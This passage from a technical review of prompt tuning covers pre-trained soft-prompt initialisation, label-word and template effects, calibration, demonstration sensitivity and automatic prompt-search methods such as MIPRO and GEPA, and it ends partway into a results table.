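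For each format, Gu and colleagues sampled 10 gigabytes of text and trained a soft prompt for up to 200,000 steps of 256 examples each. They kept the prompt with the lowest error on held-out examples. For each target task, they started from this prompt's 100 vectors and trained on the 32 labelled examples as before. PPT is therefore few-shot only in the target task, because the prompt may already have been trained on about 51 million examples (with repeats, if the text runs out). Each format needs this earlier training only once, and other tasks can then reuse the prompt.

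The sentiment version also relies on human labels. RoBERTa learned to judge sentiment from Yelp-5, a labelled collection of reviews, and chose the correct label out of five for about 71% of the held-out reviews. The sentiment prompt's pre-training data is therefore not fully unsupervised, although Gu and colleagues describe their pre-training data that way. A gain on film reviews could come partly from the Yelp reviewers' ratings.

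Another variant, unified PPT, avoids these labels by turning every task into multiple choice. For a film review, the options are the label words. Unified PPT trains a single soft prompt only to pick the neighbouring sentence from two to 16 options, then uses it to initialise the prompt for every task. Hybrid PPT keeps the separate formats but adds a hand-written template.

### Results with 32 examples

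The table below compares these variants with random initialisation and full fine-tuning, all on T5-XXL. SST-5 is a five-class version of SST-2. The RACE tasks are reading comprehension questions from middle-school and high-school English exams. RTE and CB test whether one statement follows from another. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for CB, which is scored by F1, a measure combining precision and recall. Standard deviations over five seeds are in brackets.

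| Task | Full fine-tuning | Random start | Plain PPT | Hybrid PPT | Unified PPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.4 (0.8) | 70.5 (15.5) | 93.5 (0.3) | 93.8 (0.1) | 94.4 (0.3) |
| SST-5 | 40.6 (2.0) | 32.3 (8.3) | 50.2 (0.7) | 50.1 (0.5) | 46.0 (1.3) |
| RACE, middle school | 62.9 (3.9) | 34.7 (8.2) | 60.0 (1.2) | 62.5 (0.9) | 58.0 (0.9) |
| RACE, high school | 54.8 (3.0) | 31.6 (3.5) | 53.0 (0.4) | 52.2 (0.7) | 49.9 (1.3) |
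| BoolQ | 80.8 (2.4) | 61.0 (5.3) | 66.4 (5.7) | 82.0 (1.0) | 76.0 (2.7) |
| RTE | 64.1 (2.0) | 53.5 (3.5) | 58.9 (1.6) | 59.8 (3.2) | 65.8 (2.1) |
| CB | 86.5 (5.3) | 50.7 (4.1) | 71.2 (6.2) | 73.2 (7.0) | 82.2 (5.4) |

Every PPT variant beat the random start on every task, often by more than 20 points. Unified PPT reached 94.4% on SST-2 without the Yelp labels, so the result on that task does not depend on them. On SST-5, which requires distinguishing degrees of praise, the sentiment-trained prompts scored about four points higher than the unified one, so the labels may have helped.

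These scores are also evidence that T5-XXL could already judge sentiment. Unified PPT left the weights unchanged, its pre-training contained no sentiment labels, and 32 examples are few for learning the task from scratch. The low average for random starts therefore reflects a failure to find a good prompt rather than a missing ability. Mistaking the first for the second matters in safety testing.

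On BoolQ, the gain from pre-training depended heavily on the format. Plain PPT added only about five points, less than a hand-written template, which reached 79.8% without pre-training. Gu and colleagues treat BoolQ as a sentence-pair task, and deciding whether two sentences are neighbours may be poor preparation for answering a question about a passage. The three pre-trained variants range from 66.4% to 82.0%, so knowing only that a soft prompt was pre-trained gives little indication of how well it will work.

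Pre-training usually made the results more stable as well. Plain PPT had a smaller standard deviation than random starts on five of the seven tasks, including SST-2, where it fell from 15.5 to 0.3. On the other two, BoolQ and CB, the standard deviation was slightly higher with plain PPT, at around six points, which does not support Gu and colleagues' statement that the variance stays low across all datasets.

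Some of the improvement could come from the multiple-choice format instead of the pre-trained start. Gu and colleagues checked this on two topic-classification tasks, with eight training examples per class. On TNews, which has 14 topics, a random start scored 41.2% in the ordinary format and only 11.8% in the multiple-choice format. With a pre-trained start, the multiple-choice format scored 50.6%, compared with 43.2% for full fine-tuning. On the other task, which has ten topics, the multiple-choice format scored 60.8% from a random start and 70.5% from a pre-trained one. The format alone thus did not help, and on TNews it greatly lowered the score unless the prompt was pre-trained.

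### Does PPT beat full fine-tuning?

Plain PPT outperforms full fine-tuning on only two of the seven English tasks, the sentiment tasks SST-2 and SST-5, although Gu and colleagues say that PPT does so on most of them. Taking the best of the three PPT variants for each task adds BoolQ and RTE, but this means choosing the variant after seeing the test scores. The margins on BoolQ and RTE, 1.2 and 1.7 points, are also smaller than the standard deviations of full fine-tuning, so only the two sentiment tasks show a clear advantage.

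The claim holds for the Chinese tasks. With CPM-2, a Chinese model that also has 11 billion weights, plain PPT beat full fine-tuning on all seven. For example, it scored 90.1% against 86.1% on a sentiment task, and 85.4% against 81.8% on a multiple-choice task called CCPM. Some of the other wins are less meaningful. PPT scored 59.1% against 58.8% on LCQMC, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. It scored 40.1% against 38.5% on OCNLI, a three-class task on which guessing would give about 33%, so neither method got the model to do that task well.

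### More training data

A pre-trained start helps less as the number of labelled examples grows. On CB and the middle-school RACE task, Gu and colleagues found that PPT consistently beat a random start with 32 to 128 examples. With 256 examples, both methods and full fine-tuning gave similar results.

With the full training sets, the few-shot differences mostly disappeared. The gap between plain PPT and a random start fell from 23 points to 0.1 on SST-2, and from 25 points to 0.9 on the middle-school RACE task. On BoolQ and CB, plain PPT was slightly behind the random start. Full fine-tuning scored best on the middle-school RACE task, BoolQ and CB, and some version of PPT scored best on the other four tasks, usually by about a point or less.

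A good initialisation reduced training time. A single training step on SST-2 took about 0.8 seconds for prompt tuning and 4.4 seconds for full fine-tuning, but prompt tuning from a random initialisation needed so many more steps that it took longer overall. PPT, which starts from a pre-trained prompt, needed fewer steps, though still somewhat more than full fine-tuning.

### Training a start to be easy to adapt

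In *Learning a Better Initialization for Soft Prompts via Meta-Learning*, Huang, Qian and Yu (2022) argue that PPT learns too much about its pre-training data. PPT trains a prompt to do well on the general task, but a good starting point does well on a new task after a little more training. Their method, MetaPT, optimises for this directly.

MetaPT first sorts the pre-training sentences into ten clusters by meaning and treats each cluster as a small task of its own. If P is the current soft prompt and L_i measures its error on cluster i, each round of training does two things:

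trial step for each cluster:  P_i = P − α·∇L_i(P)

actual update:  P ← P − β·∇ Σ L_i(P_i)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to P, and α and β are the step sizes. The trial step adapts a copy of the prompt to some examples from one cluster. The program then measures the adapted copy's error on other examples from the same cluster, adds up these errors, and changes the original prompt to reduce the total. A prompt that fits the pre-training data well but adapts badly scores poorly.

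Huang and colleagues tested MetaPT on T5-Base, which has 220 million weights, using seven sentiment tasks and 40 labelled examples. MetaPT beat PPT on all seven tasks and full fine-tuning on six. On laptop reviews, for instance, it scored 70.9%, against 56.4% for PPT and 62.5% for full fine-tuning. Its results also varied less between runs than PPT's on every task. The gain depended on clustering by meaning. On SST-5, the best version scored 46.2%, while the version with random clusters scored 43.0%, about the same as PPT.

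The automatic sentiment labels that both methods use can be wrong. The labelling model confidently marked a neutral news sentence about troop numbers in Juba as "terrible". On SST-5, MetaPT correctly classified only 22% of the truly "terrible" reviews when it used these labels, compared with 61% when it was trained directly on the labelled Yelp reviews.

The same experiments cast doubt on the fine-tuning baseline in the original PPT study. Gu and colleagues got 74.6% on SST-2 with full fine-tuning of T5-Base, while Huang and colleagues got 88.3% with different training settings and only slightly more examples. On SST-5, Huang and colleagues' small fine-tuned model scored 43.6%, higher than the 40.6% from Gu and colleagues' fine-tuned T5-XXL. With this stronger baseline, full fine-tuning beat PPT on five of the seven tasks. PPT's lead in the 2021 results may therefore be partly due to poorly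 chosen fine-tuning settings, although the small model could also benefit less from a pre-trained prompt.

### Making the start matter less

Pre-training a soft prompt requires a suitable general task and a lot of computation. Other methods instead initialise the prompt with one learned on a related task. Li and colleagues describe SPoT, which trains prompts on tasks with plenty of labelled data, finds the prompt most similar to an early version of the target task's prompt, and starts from it. This works best when the tasks are alike, so it is least useful for an ability that no existing dataset covers.

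Razdaibiedina and colleagues tried to make prompt tuning less dependent on its start without any pre-training. In their method, residual prompt tuning, each vector P_i first passes through a small network φ, and the model receives the sum of the vector and the network's output:

P'_i = P_i + φ(P_i)

Training adjusts both the vectors and the small network they all share. This is a reparameterisation, like the one in prefix-tuning, so the result is still an ordinary soft prompt.

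Compared with ordinary prompt tuning, this method raised T5-Large's average SuperGLUE score by about seven points with five training examples per class, and by about two points with 20. But Razdaibiedina and colleagues used the same training examples in every run, so these tests do not show how much the result depends on the choice of examples.

A separate experiment tested sensitivity to initialisation on four tasks, using T5-Base, ten vectors and full training sets. Starting from words instead of random numbers improved ordinary prompt tuning by 1.5 points on average and residual prompt tuning by 0.8. On CB, the smallest dataset, the difference fell from 4.5 points with ordinary prompt tuning to 0.3 with residual prompt tuning. But on RTE it rose from zero to 3.1, so initialisation can still matter with the residual method. The method was more clearly robust to the learning rate, as changes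 between 0.01 and 10 moved T5-Large's average score by less than two points.

With T5-Large and 100 prompt vectors, residual prompt tuning scored 74.5 on SuperGLUE, no better than ordinary prompt tuning and 7.8 points below full fine-tuning. This score is not directly comparable with those of Lester and colleagues, because it came from the original version of T5, whose pre-training included some labelled data, while they used a later version pre-trained without any.

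Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, start from random prompt vectors and add a training penalty that encourages the vectors to keep similar distances from their neighbours. They report that, with ten training examples per task, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.2% to 20.5% for a model with two billion weights and from 72.0% to 77.2% for one with 14 billion. They tested on only 100 problems, so a score near 20% is uncertain by about four points and the size of the gain is not well established. They used the same kind of random start throughout, so the results don't show whether the penalty would still help a pre-trained prompt.

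### Starting from a space

Lester, Gu, Razdaibiedina and their colleagues all used T5 to compare random numbers with words as starting values. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple returned to the question with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images as well as text. They tuned soft prompts for finding objects in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs and industrial scans. Each task had ten examples, and the prompt had only one to three vectors, placed between the image and the text instead of in front of both.

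The researchers compared five ways of initialising the soft prompt on nine datasets. They scored each by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how accurately the model locates and names objects. Without a soft prompt, the model averaged 8.9.

| Starting values | Average score | Sports pictures (lacrosse) | Wood defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of a single space | 12.4 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
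| Random numbers | 9.9 | 21.2 | 13.1 |
| The word "detect" | 9.6 | 6.6 | 10.8 |
| Names of the object classes | 9.0 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| Average of all token embeddings | 7.5 | 14.4 | 7.4 |

Their explanation is that a space hardly changes what the prompt means, so training starts from the model's normal behaviour and changes it only where that helps. A meaningful word can disrupt that behaviour from the start, and training must then correct the disruption with very few examples. This might also explain why random words did so badly in Gu and colleagues' pilot, which put 100 of them before each review, but nobody has repeated that experiment with a row of spaces.

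The advantage of starting from a space is less certain than the averages suggest. Each score comes from a single run, and scores in these experiments varied by 20 to 28% between random seeds. The space was best, or tied for best, on five of the eight datasets where the model could do the task at all. The study's text mentions only one exception, but its results show three, including the wood defects in the table. The researchers also chose the prompt lengths using tests that started from a space, which may have favoured that start. On the ninth dataset, of dental images, every start scored zero. Fine-tuning with LoRA scored less than one point on the medical images, so a poor start was probably not the main obstacle there.

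Lester and colleagues got their best results by initialising the prompt with label words, whereas class names were among the weaker initialisations here. The experiments differ in model, task, amount of data and prompt length, and no study has varied these one at a time, so one cannot assume that any particular initialisation will be best for a new model.

Trying several starts and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples can fail when there are few such examples. The researchers repeated their method on a second model, Gemma-4-12B, and used part of the ten examples to choose the start, the learning rate and other settings. The chosen settings beat their comparison by an average of 11.0 points on the held-out examples. On the test data, they beat the model without a soft prompt by only 0.8 points on average, and they made it worse on three of eight datasets. The measure used for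 choosing also matters. On Qwen3-VL-8B, starting from the average embedding gave the lowest validation loss on every dataset but the worst average score on the task itself.

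## Few-shot experiments on label words and prompt templates

A tuned prompt's score also depends on the label words and the template, both chosen before training. In one part of their pilot on T5-XXL, Gu and colleagues varied only these two choices. They started every soft prompt from random values and trained it on 32 film reviews. Average accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 87.6%.

### From word probabilities to a class

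To classify a review, the test program keeps only the probabilities that the model gives to the label words, rescales them to add up to 1, and picks the class whose word has the higher probability. Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.22 and "Negative" 0.18, with the remaining 0.60 spread over other words. The rescaled probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so the program records the review as positive.

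The label a model gives a review may have little to do with the review itself. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a prompt with one negative and one positive example, followed by "N/A" in place of the next review. An unbiased classifier would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They traced such bias to GPT-3's tendency to give answers that were frequent in the prompt, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common in its training text. On DBPedia, a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

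Their remedy, contextual calibration, divides each share by the share the same word gets for an input without content:

calibrated score of class y = p(y | review) / p(y | "N/A")

In the example above, the positive class scores 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and the negative class scores 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the answer changes to negative. With two classes, calibration moves the threshold, and a review now needs a positive share above 61.8% instead of 50% to be classified as positive.

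The gains were sometimes very large. With no examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia and from 43.9% to 73.9% on AGNews, which has four news topics. Someone who saw only the uncalibrated scores would have badly underestimated how well the model could sort texts by topic.

Calibration cannot fix a prompt that ranks reviews badly, because moving a threshold does not change which reviews the model rates as more positive than others. On RTE with one example, the largest model scored 62.9% without calibration and 62.8% with it. Results also depend on the choice of empty input. On SST-2, calibrating with the word "the" raised the score from 66.5% to 69.1%, while calibrating with "the man." raised it to 79.4%. The method also needs token probabilities, which text-only access does not provide.

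In principle, prompt tuning alone can remove a constant bias towards one word, because training raises the probability of the correct word for both classes. But 32 examples may not be enough for this.

### Label words and templates in the PPT pilot

Gu and colleagues ran each combination with five random seeds. The first label word in each pair stands for a favourable review. People wrote the first three templates, and a program generated the two that begin with "a".

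| Text added to the review | Label words | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | good / bad | 70.5 | 15.5 |
| It was ____. (after the review) | good / bad | 87.6 | 6.6 |
| Just ____! (before the review) | good / bad | 86.0 | 8.1 |
| All in all, it was ____. (after the review) | good / bad | 83.4 | 8.3 |
| a ____. (after the review) | good / bad | 81.6 | 13.8 |
| A ____ one. (after the review) | good / bad | 81.2 | 2.2 |
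| It was ____. (after the review) | great / terrible | 86.9 | 7.9 |
| It was ____. (after the review) | bad / good | 76.3 | 11.7 |
| It was ____. (after the review) | dog / cat | 60.0 | 7.6 |

With only five runs, many of these averages are imprecise. The standard error of the average (the standard deviation divided by √5) is about 3 points for the best combination. By this measure:

- "good/bad" and "great/terrible" are indistinguishable, since they differ by 0.7 points with a standard error of about 4.6.
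- The 11.3-point loss from reversing the labels is probably real but not firmly established, because its standard error is about 6.
- The 27.6-point gap between "good/bad" and "dog/cat" is clear, at about six times its standard error.
- The 6.4-point gap between the best and worst templates is uncertain. It is about twice its standard error, but picking the two extremes out of five exaggerates the difference.

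All five templates did better than no template, but the no-template average is too imprecise to show how large the gain is. These figures treat the runs as independent. Gu and colleagues used the same five seeds throughout, so comparing runs with the same seed might be more precise, but it would require the individual scores.

The two generated templates had almost the same average, but their standard deviations were 13.8 and 2.2. Someone who can do only one training run could therefore easily get a result below 70% with the first template.

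Templates also helped on tasks other than film reviews. Gu and colleagues used the pilot to pick one template for each task format. Adding it to randomly initialised prompts raised the average score on all seven English tasks, by between 3.3 points on RTE and 18.8 on both BoolQ and the middle-school RACE questions. Templates did not always make results more stable. On the Chinese multiple-choice task CCPM, the template raised the average from 31.0% to 46.6% but also raised the standard deviation from 9.7 to 15.0.

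### Misleading and irrelevant instructions

A template could help because the model uses its meaning as an instruction, or only because it provides a natural place for the answer. Researchers tested this and related questions with hand-written prompts between 2021 and 2023. Their models were much weaker than current ones, so the effect sizes in this and the next two subsections are not estimates for today's systems.

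Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fell into five groups:

- **instructive**, such as "Are we justified in saying that";
- **moderately misleading**, such as asking whether the second sentence paraphrases the first;
- **extremely misleading**, such as asking whether the text is sports news;
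- **irrelevant**, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes;
- **null**, with no text besides the two sentences.

The models were ALBERT (a relative of BERT), T5, GPT-3 and T0, a version of T5 that its developers had trained to follow instructions. In the few-shot experiments, only GPT-3 stayed frozen, with 16 solved examples in its prompt. The experiments trained the weights of the other models on up to 256 examples.

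Irrelevant templates worked about as well as instructive ones in all the few-shot comparisons. The effect of misleading templates varied from model to model, and null templates did far worse on average. With GPT-3, only the null templates differed clearly from the others. These results fit the PPT pilot, where every template did better than no template, and suggest that much of a template's benefit came from something other than its meaning as an instruction.

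In a test without any examples, T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a misleading one that asked whether the text was grammatical. If it had followed the misleading instruction, it would have scored only 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical. However, T0++ was the only model that did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other group of templates, so more instruction training may have made it more sensitive to what templates mean.

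These results mean that evaluators cannot conclude from a high score that the model followed the instruction as written. They also suggest that an imperfectly worded prompt can still reveal an ability, at least on a familiar kind of task that the model can recognise from the input alone.

### Wrong labels in the examples

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether solved examples in a prompt (often called demonstrations) help because they show the model which label belongs to which input. They replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set. The experiments covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt, and six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights.

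Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In another test, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice tasks even when every label was wrong. In classification, however, entirely wrong labels lowered its score by nearly 10 points.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the input. The drop was at most 2 points in the reverse set-up, called a channel model, which selects the label that makes the input text most probable and does not have to produce the label itself. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly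 by showing which answers are possible, what the inputs look like and the format in which the two appear together.

That explanation agrees with the Bayesian account of prompting, in which a prompt provides evidence about which known task is active. But some of the losses were small because the models were already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. Min and colleagues note that several models, including GPT-J in classification, were not significantly better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels. The two largest models were also tested on only six datasets, with three random seeds.

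### The order of examples and the format of the text

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four labelled film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 billion to 175 billion weights. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy on SST-2 and others about 50%, no better than guessing. With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern and traced part of it to the model's tendency to repeat labels near the end of the prompt. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative.

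Good orders did not carry over between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down. Calibration raised accuracy but left large differences between orders. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose an order without more labelled data. They had the model generate unlabelled test sentences, then preferred orders that led it to predict a balanced mix of labels for those sentences. For the GPT-2 model with 0.8 billion weights, this raised the SST-2 average from 74.5% to 84.8% and cut the standard deviation from 10.3 to 4.1.

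Larger models varied less on easy tasks. The standard deviation for the largest GPT-3 model was 0.6 on SST-2, but 7.3 on Subj, where the task is to separate subjective from objective sentences. Because of the cost, Lu and colleagues tested that model with only two sets of examples and 12 orders.

Changing a prompt's formatting can affect accuracy even when the words and examples stay the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style on 53 tasks. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two Falcon models and GPT-3.5. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

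Such cases were rare. When Sclar and colleagues tried ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, although the largest was 76. A wider search finds larger gaps. With 320 formats, the median was 17.1 points for the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, whose largest gap was 56. More examples, larger models and instruction tuning (further training on following instructions) did not remove these gaps.

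The scoring method also affected how sensitive the results were to formatting. About 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points when the model's output had to begin with the exact expected answer, but only 11% did when the program compared the probabilities of the permitted answers. Some of the apparent sensitivity, though by no means all of it, therefore came from models not writing their answer in the expected form.

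### What has changed in newer models

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compares rigid rules for extracting answers with marking by a second language model. When the second model marked the answers, scores varied much less between prompts and average accuracy rose, because the rigid rules had rejected valid answers. The paper concludes that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier work is "an artifact of heuristic evaluation". Carefully designed extraction rules gave similarly stable results without a model as the judge.

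Sclar and colleagues still found large gaps for LLaMA-2 with probability-based scoring, which needs no answer extraction, so better marking does not explain everything. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. This result, like the early work on order, concerns prompts with several examples, where the model has to recognise a pattern in the text. An evaluator who gives a plain instruction and no examples avoids this particular problem.

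Reviews of the field differ in emphasis on whether larger models are more stable:

- *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cites evidence that larger and fine-tuned models tend to vary less.
- *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which sensitivity to format fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but did not disappear.
- *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) stresses that the instability does not vanish with scale. It cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2.

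These findings are compatible, since an effect can shrink without disappearing. The Llama 2 result also comes from a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) compares instruction-tuned models with the models they were tuned from, using multiple-choice questions with different styles of option label. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons, but it narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst label styles in only five. Tuning can therefore improve a model's performance on a task without making it less sensitive to how the options are labelled.

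The examples in a prompt also matter. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that good examples often give weak results in a bad order, though *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* cites work in which prompts with hundreds of examples were much less sensitive to order. When a prompt has only one example, its label can affect the results, and the best label may depend on the model. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 did best at judging whether one sentence follows from another when the example was a case where it does, while Mistral did best with other labels.

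Min and colleagues found that unlabelled examples were generally no better than no examples. Similarly, in *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit advertising, Mistral performed worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with none.

There is much less evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Zhao and colleagues' calibration method does not apply to them directly, because the first token such a model produces is not a label word and its final answer depends on intermediate text that varies with the input.

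### Reversed and unrelated label words

The reversed labels in the PPT pilot show how far a learned soft prompt can override the ordinary meaning of words. Accuracy was 87.6% with "good/bad" and averaged 76.3% with the labels reversed. If the prompt had left the words' meanings alone and the model had classified reviews equally well, only about 12% of its answers would have matched the reversed labels (100 − 87.6). Training on 32 examples, with no change to the model's weights, had evidently produced a prompt that made the model write "bad" for most favourable reviews.

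Average accuracy was 11.3 points lower with the reversed labels than with the natural ones, and the standard deviation rose from 6.6 to 11.7, so some runs probably learned the reversal well and others poorly.

Unrelated words were harder still, and 60.0% with "dog/cat" is only modestly above guessing. The model may already separate favourable from unfavourable reviews when it chooses between "good" and "bad", so the prompt only has to reverse that distinction. Nothing in the model's training connects film reviews with dogs and cats, so the prompt would have to build the whole connection. Gu and colleagues tried only one unrelated pair with one template, so other pairs might do better.

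Training all the weights does not easily solve this problem either. In Webson and Pavlick's experiments with ALBERT, reversing "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy by 22.2 points after training on 32 examples. With many arbitrary label pairs, models struggled to reach 60% even after 64 examples. Even the near-synonyms "agree/disagree" did not perform as well as "yes/no" until the models had 256 examples. T0 often learned much faster from a misleading template with "yes/no" than from a proper instruction with "cat/dog". The choice of label words therefore mattered more than the meaning of the template.

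Solved examples in the prompt seem to be a weaker way of changing what a label means. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave eight open models, with one to 12 billion weights, examples in which the labels were systematically wrong, such as "positive" for every negative text. The examples overrode the usual meanings at a measured rate of zero. This agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that wrong labels often do little harm. If a model relies on the ordinary meaning of "positive", it is hard to mislead with wrong examples and, for the same reason, hard to teach a new meaning with them. The soft prompt in the PPT pilot was much better at reversing labels with a model of similar size, though the models and tasks differed and nobody has compared the two methods directly.

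Reasoning models may respond differently to contradictory examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 16 examples per class in a sentiment task and mislabelled a growing share of them. The model's written reasoning was longest when 75% of the labels were wrong and became shorter again when all of them were. This pattern suggests that the model did not ignore how labels were paired with inputs, but it does not show whether the model adopted the labels' new meanings.

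To score well with reversed labels, a model must judge whether a review is favourable and then apply an unusual code to its answer. The code has to come from the training examples, so a tuned prompt that succeeds has done more than elicit an existing ability. A low score is ambiguous because the failure could lie in either step. T5-XXL scored 60.0% with "dog/cat" as the label words and 87.6% with another pair, using the same weights, template and kind of training. An evaluator who had tried only "dog/cat" might have concluded that the model could barely judge film reviews.

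## Experiments with text prompts found by automatic search

An evaluator can use a program to try many prompts and keep the one that scores best. The *AutoPrompt* search needed the model's gradients. Newer methods need only the model's text output and a way to score it, so they also work on closed models. They ask a language model to write new candidates, and often find much better prompts than the ones they start from. But a prompt can also score best by luck, or because it leads the model to the right answers without the skill the evaluator wanted to test.

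### Combining instructions and demonstrations

MIPRO builds prompts from two parts, an instruction and a few solved examples (demonstrations). Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, designed it for programs that call a model several times, for example once to write a search query and once to answer the question. It also works for a single prompt. Later studies use a revised version called MIPROv2. The original method has three steps:

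1. The search runs the model on training questions and keeps the attempts whose final answers score well. These attempts, including their intermediate steps, become candidate demonstrations.
2. A second model writes candidate instructions. To help it, the search supplies a summary of the training data, a description of the program and some of the successful attempts.
3. The search tries combinations of instructions and demonstrations on small random batches of training questions. A statistical model uses the scores so far to predict which combinations are promising, and the search tries those next. At regular intervals it scores the leading combinations on the whole training set, and at the end it returns the one with the highest full score.

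The statistical model greatly reduces the testing needed. Ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations for each of two calls would give 10,000 combinations.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested several searches of this kind on seven tasks, mostly with Llama 3 8B answering the questions and GPT-3.5 writing the instructions. Searching over both instructions and demonstrations gave the best results on five tasks. Demonstrations usually helped more than instructions. In classifying iris flowers, for example, a search over demonstrations alone raised accuracy from 40.9% to 94.1%, while a search over instructions alone lowered it to 36.4%.

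Instructions mattered more when a few examples could not convey the rules of the task. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. In one version, the accepted answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date, a place or something else. The starting instruction stated these rules, but the model scored only 6.0%. Searching over demonstrations raised the score to 10.4%, searching over instructions to 14.6%, and searching over both to 23.3%. The researchers caution that their searches are limited in their ability to infer complex rules without a hand-written starting prompt.

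But a search can repair small mistakes in that starting prompt. The researchers had accidentally misspelt the name of one iris species, and a search over instructions raised the misspelt prompt's accuracy from 32.0% to 56.7%.

### Rewriting prompts in response to failures

MIPRO writes all its instructions before comparing them, so it cannot use mistakes that come up during the search to write better ones. TextGrad and GEPA use the mistakes from their own searches to improve their prompts.

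In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) use a language model to criticise an answer, turn the criticism into advice about the prompt, and then rewrite the prompt. The method is named after gradients but does not compute any. The researchers used GPT-4o to improve prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5 over 12 rounds of three training examples each, and kept a new prompt only if it did better on a validation set. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% at counting objects and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K. A search over demonstrations did equally well on GSM8K but reached only 84.9% at counting.

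The criticism may be wrong, and TextGrad does not check it. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that adding a check raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4%.

GEPA, a method from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, keeps a whole pool of prompts. It first divides the training data into a feedback set and a selection set. The pool starts with only the original prompt, and the search then repeats four steps:

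1. Pick a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run the model with this prompt on a few feedback examples. Record its reasoning, its answers, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Give the prompt and this record to a language model, which looks for the causes of the failures and writes a revised prompt.
4. Test the revised prompt on the same few examples. If it beats its parent, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set. Otherwise discard it.

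When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

In the first step, GEPA finds the top-scoring prompts for each selection example and discards any prompt that another one equals or beats on every example. It then picks one of the remaining prompts at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which that prompt has the top score. Always picking the prompt with the best average could use up the whole budget on small changes to one idea. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always picking the best average.

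### One round of search with invented scores

Suppose a model has to summarise customer complaints, and a scoring program marks each summary from 0 to 1 and lists what is missing. All the numbers in this example are invented. The pool contains three prompts with these scores on four selection examples:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
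| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

B has the top score on three examples and C on one, so GEPA picks B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. Suppose GEPA picks C. With C, the model summarises three complaints from the feedback set and scores 0.4 on average. The scoring program's comments show that the summaries leave out order numbers, so the rewriting model adds an instruction to include them, which gives prompt D.

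D averages 0.6 on the same three complaints, which is better than 0.4, so it enters the pool. On the selection examples it scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, an average of 0.75. If the search stopped here, it would return D. A search that always revised the prompt with the best average would have picked B and might never have found D.

### How much the searches gain

The table gives Agrawal and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 Mini. The scores are on separate test questions and run from 0 to 100.

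| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
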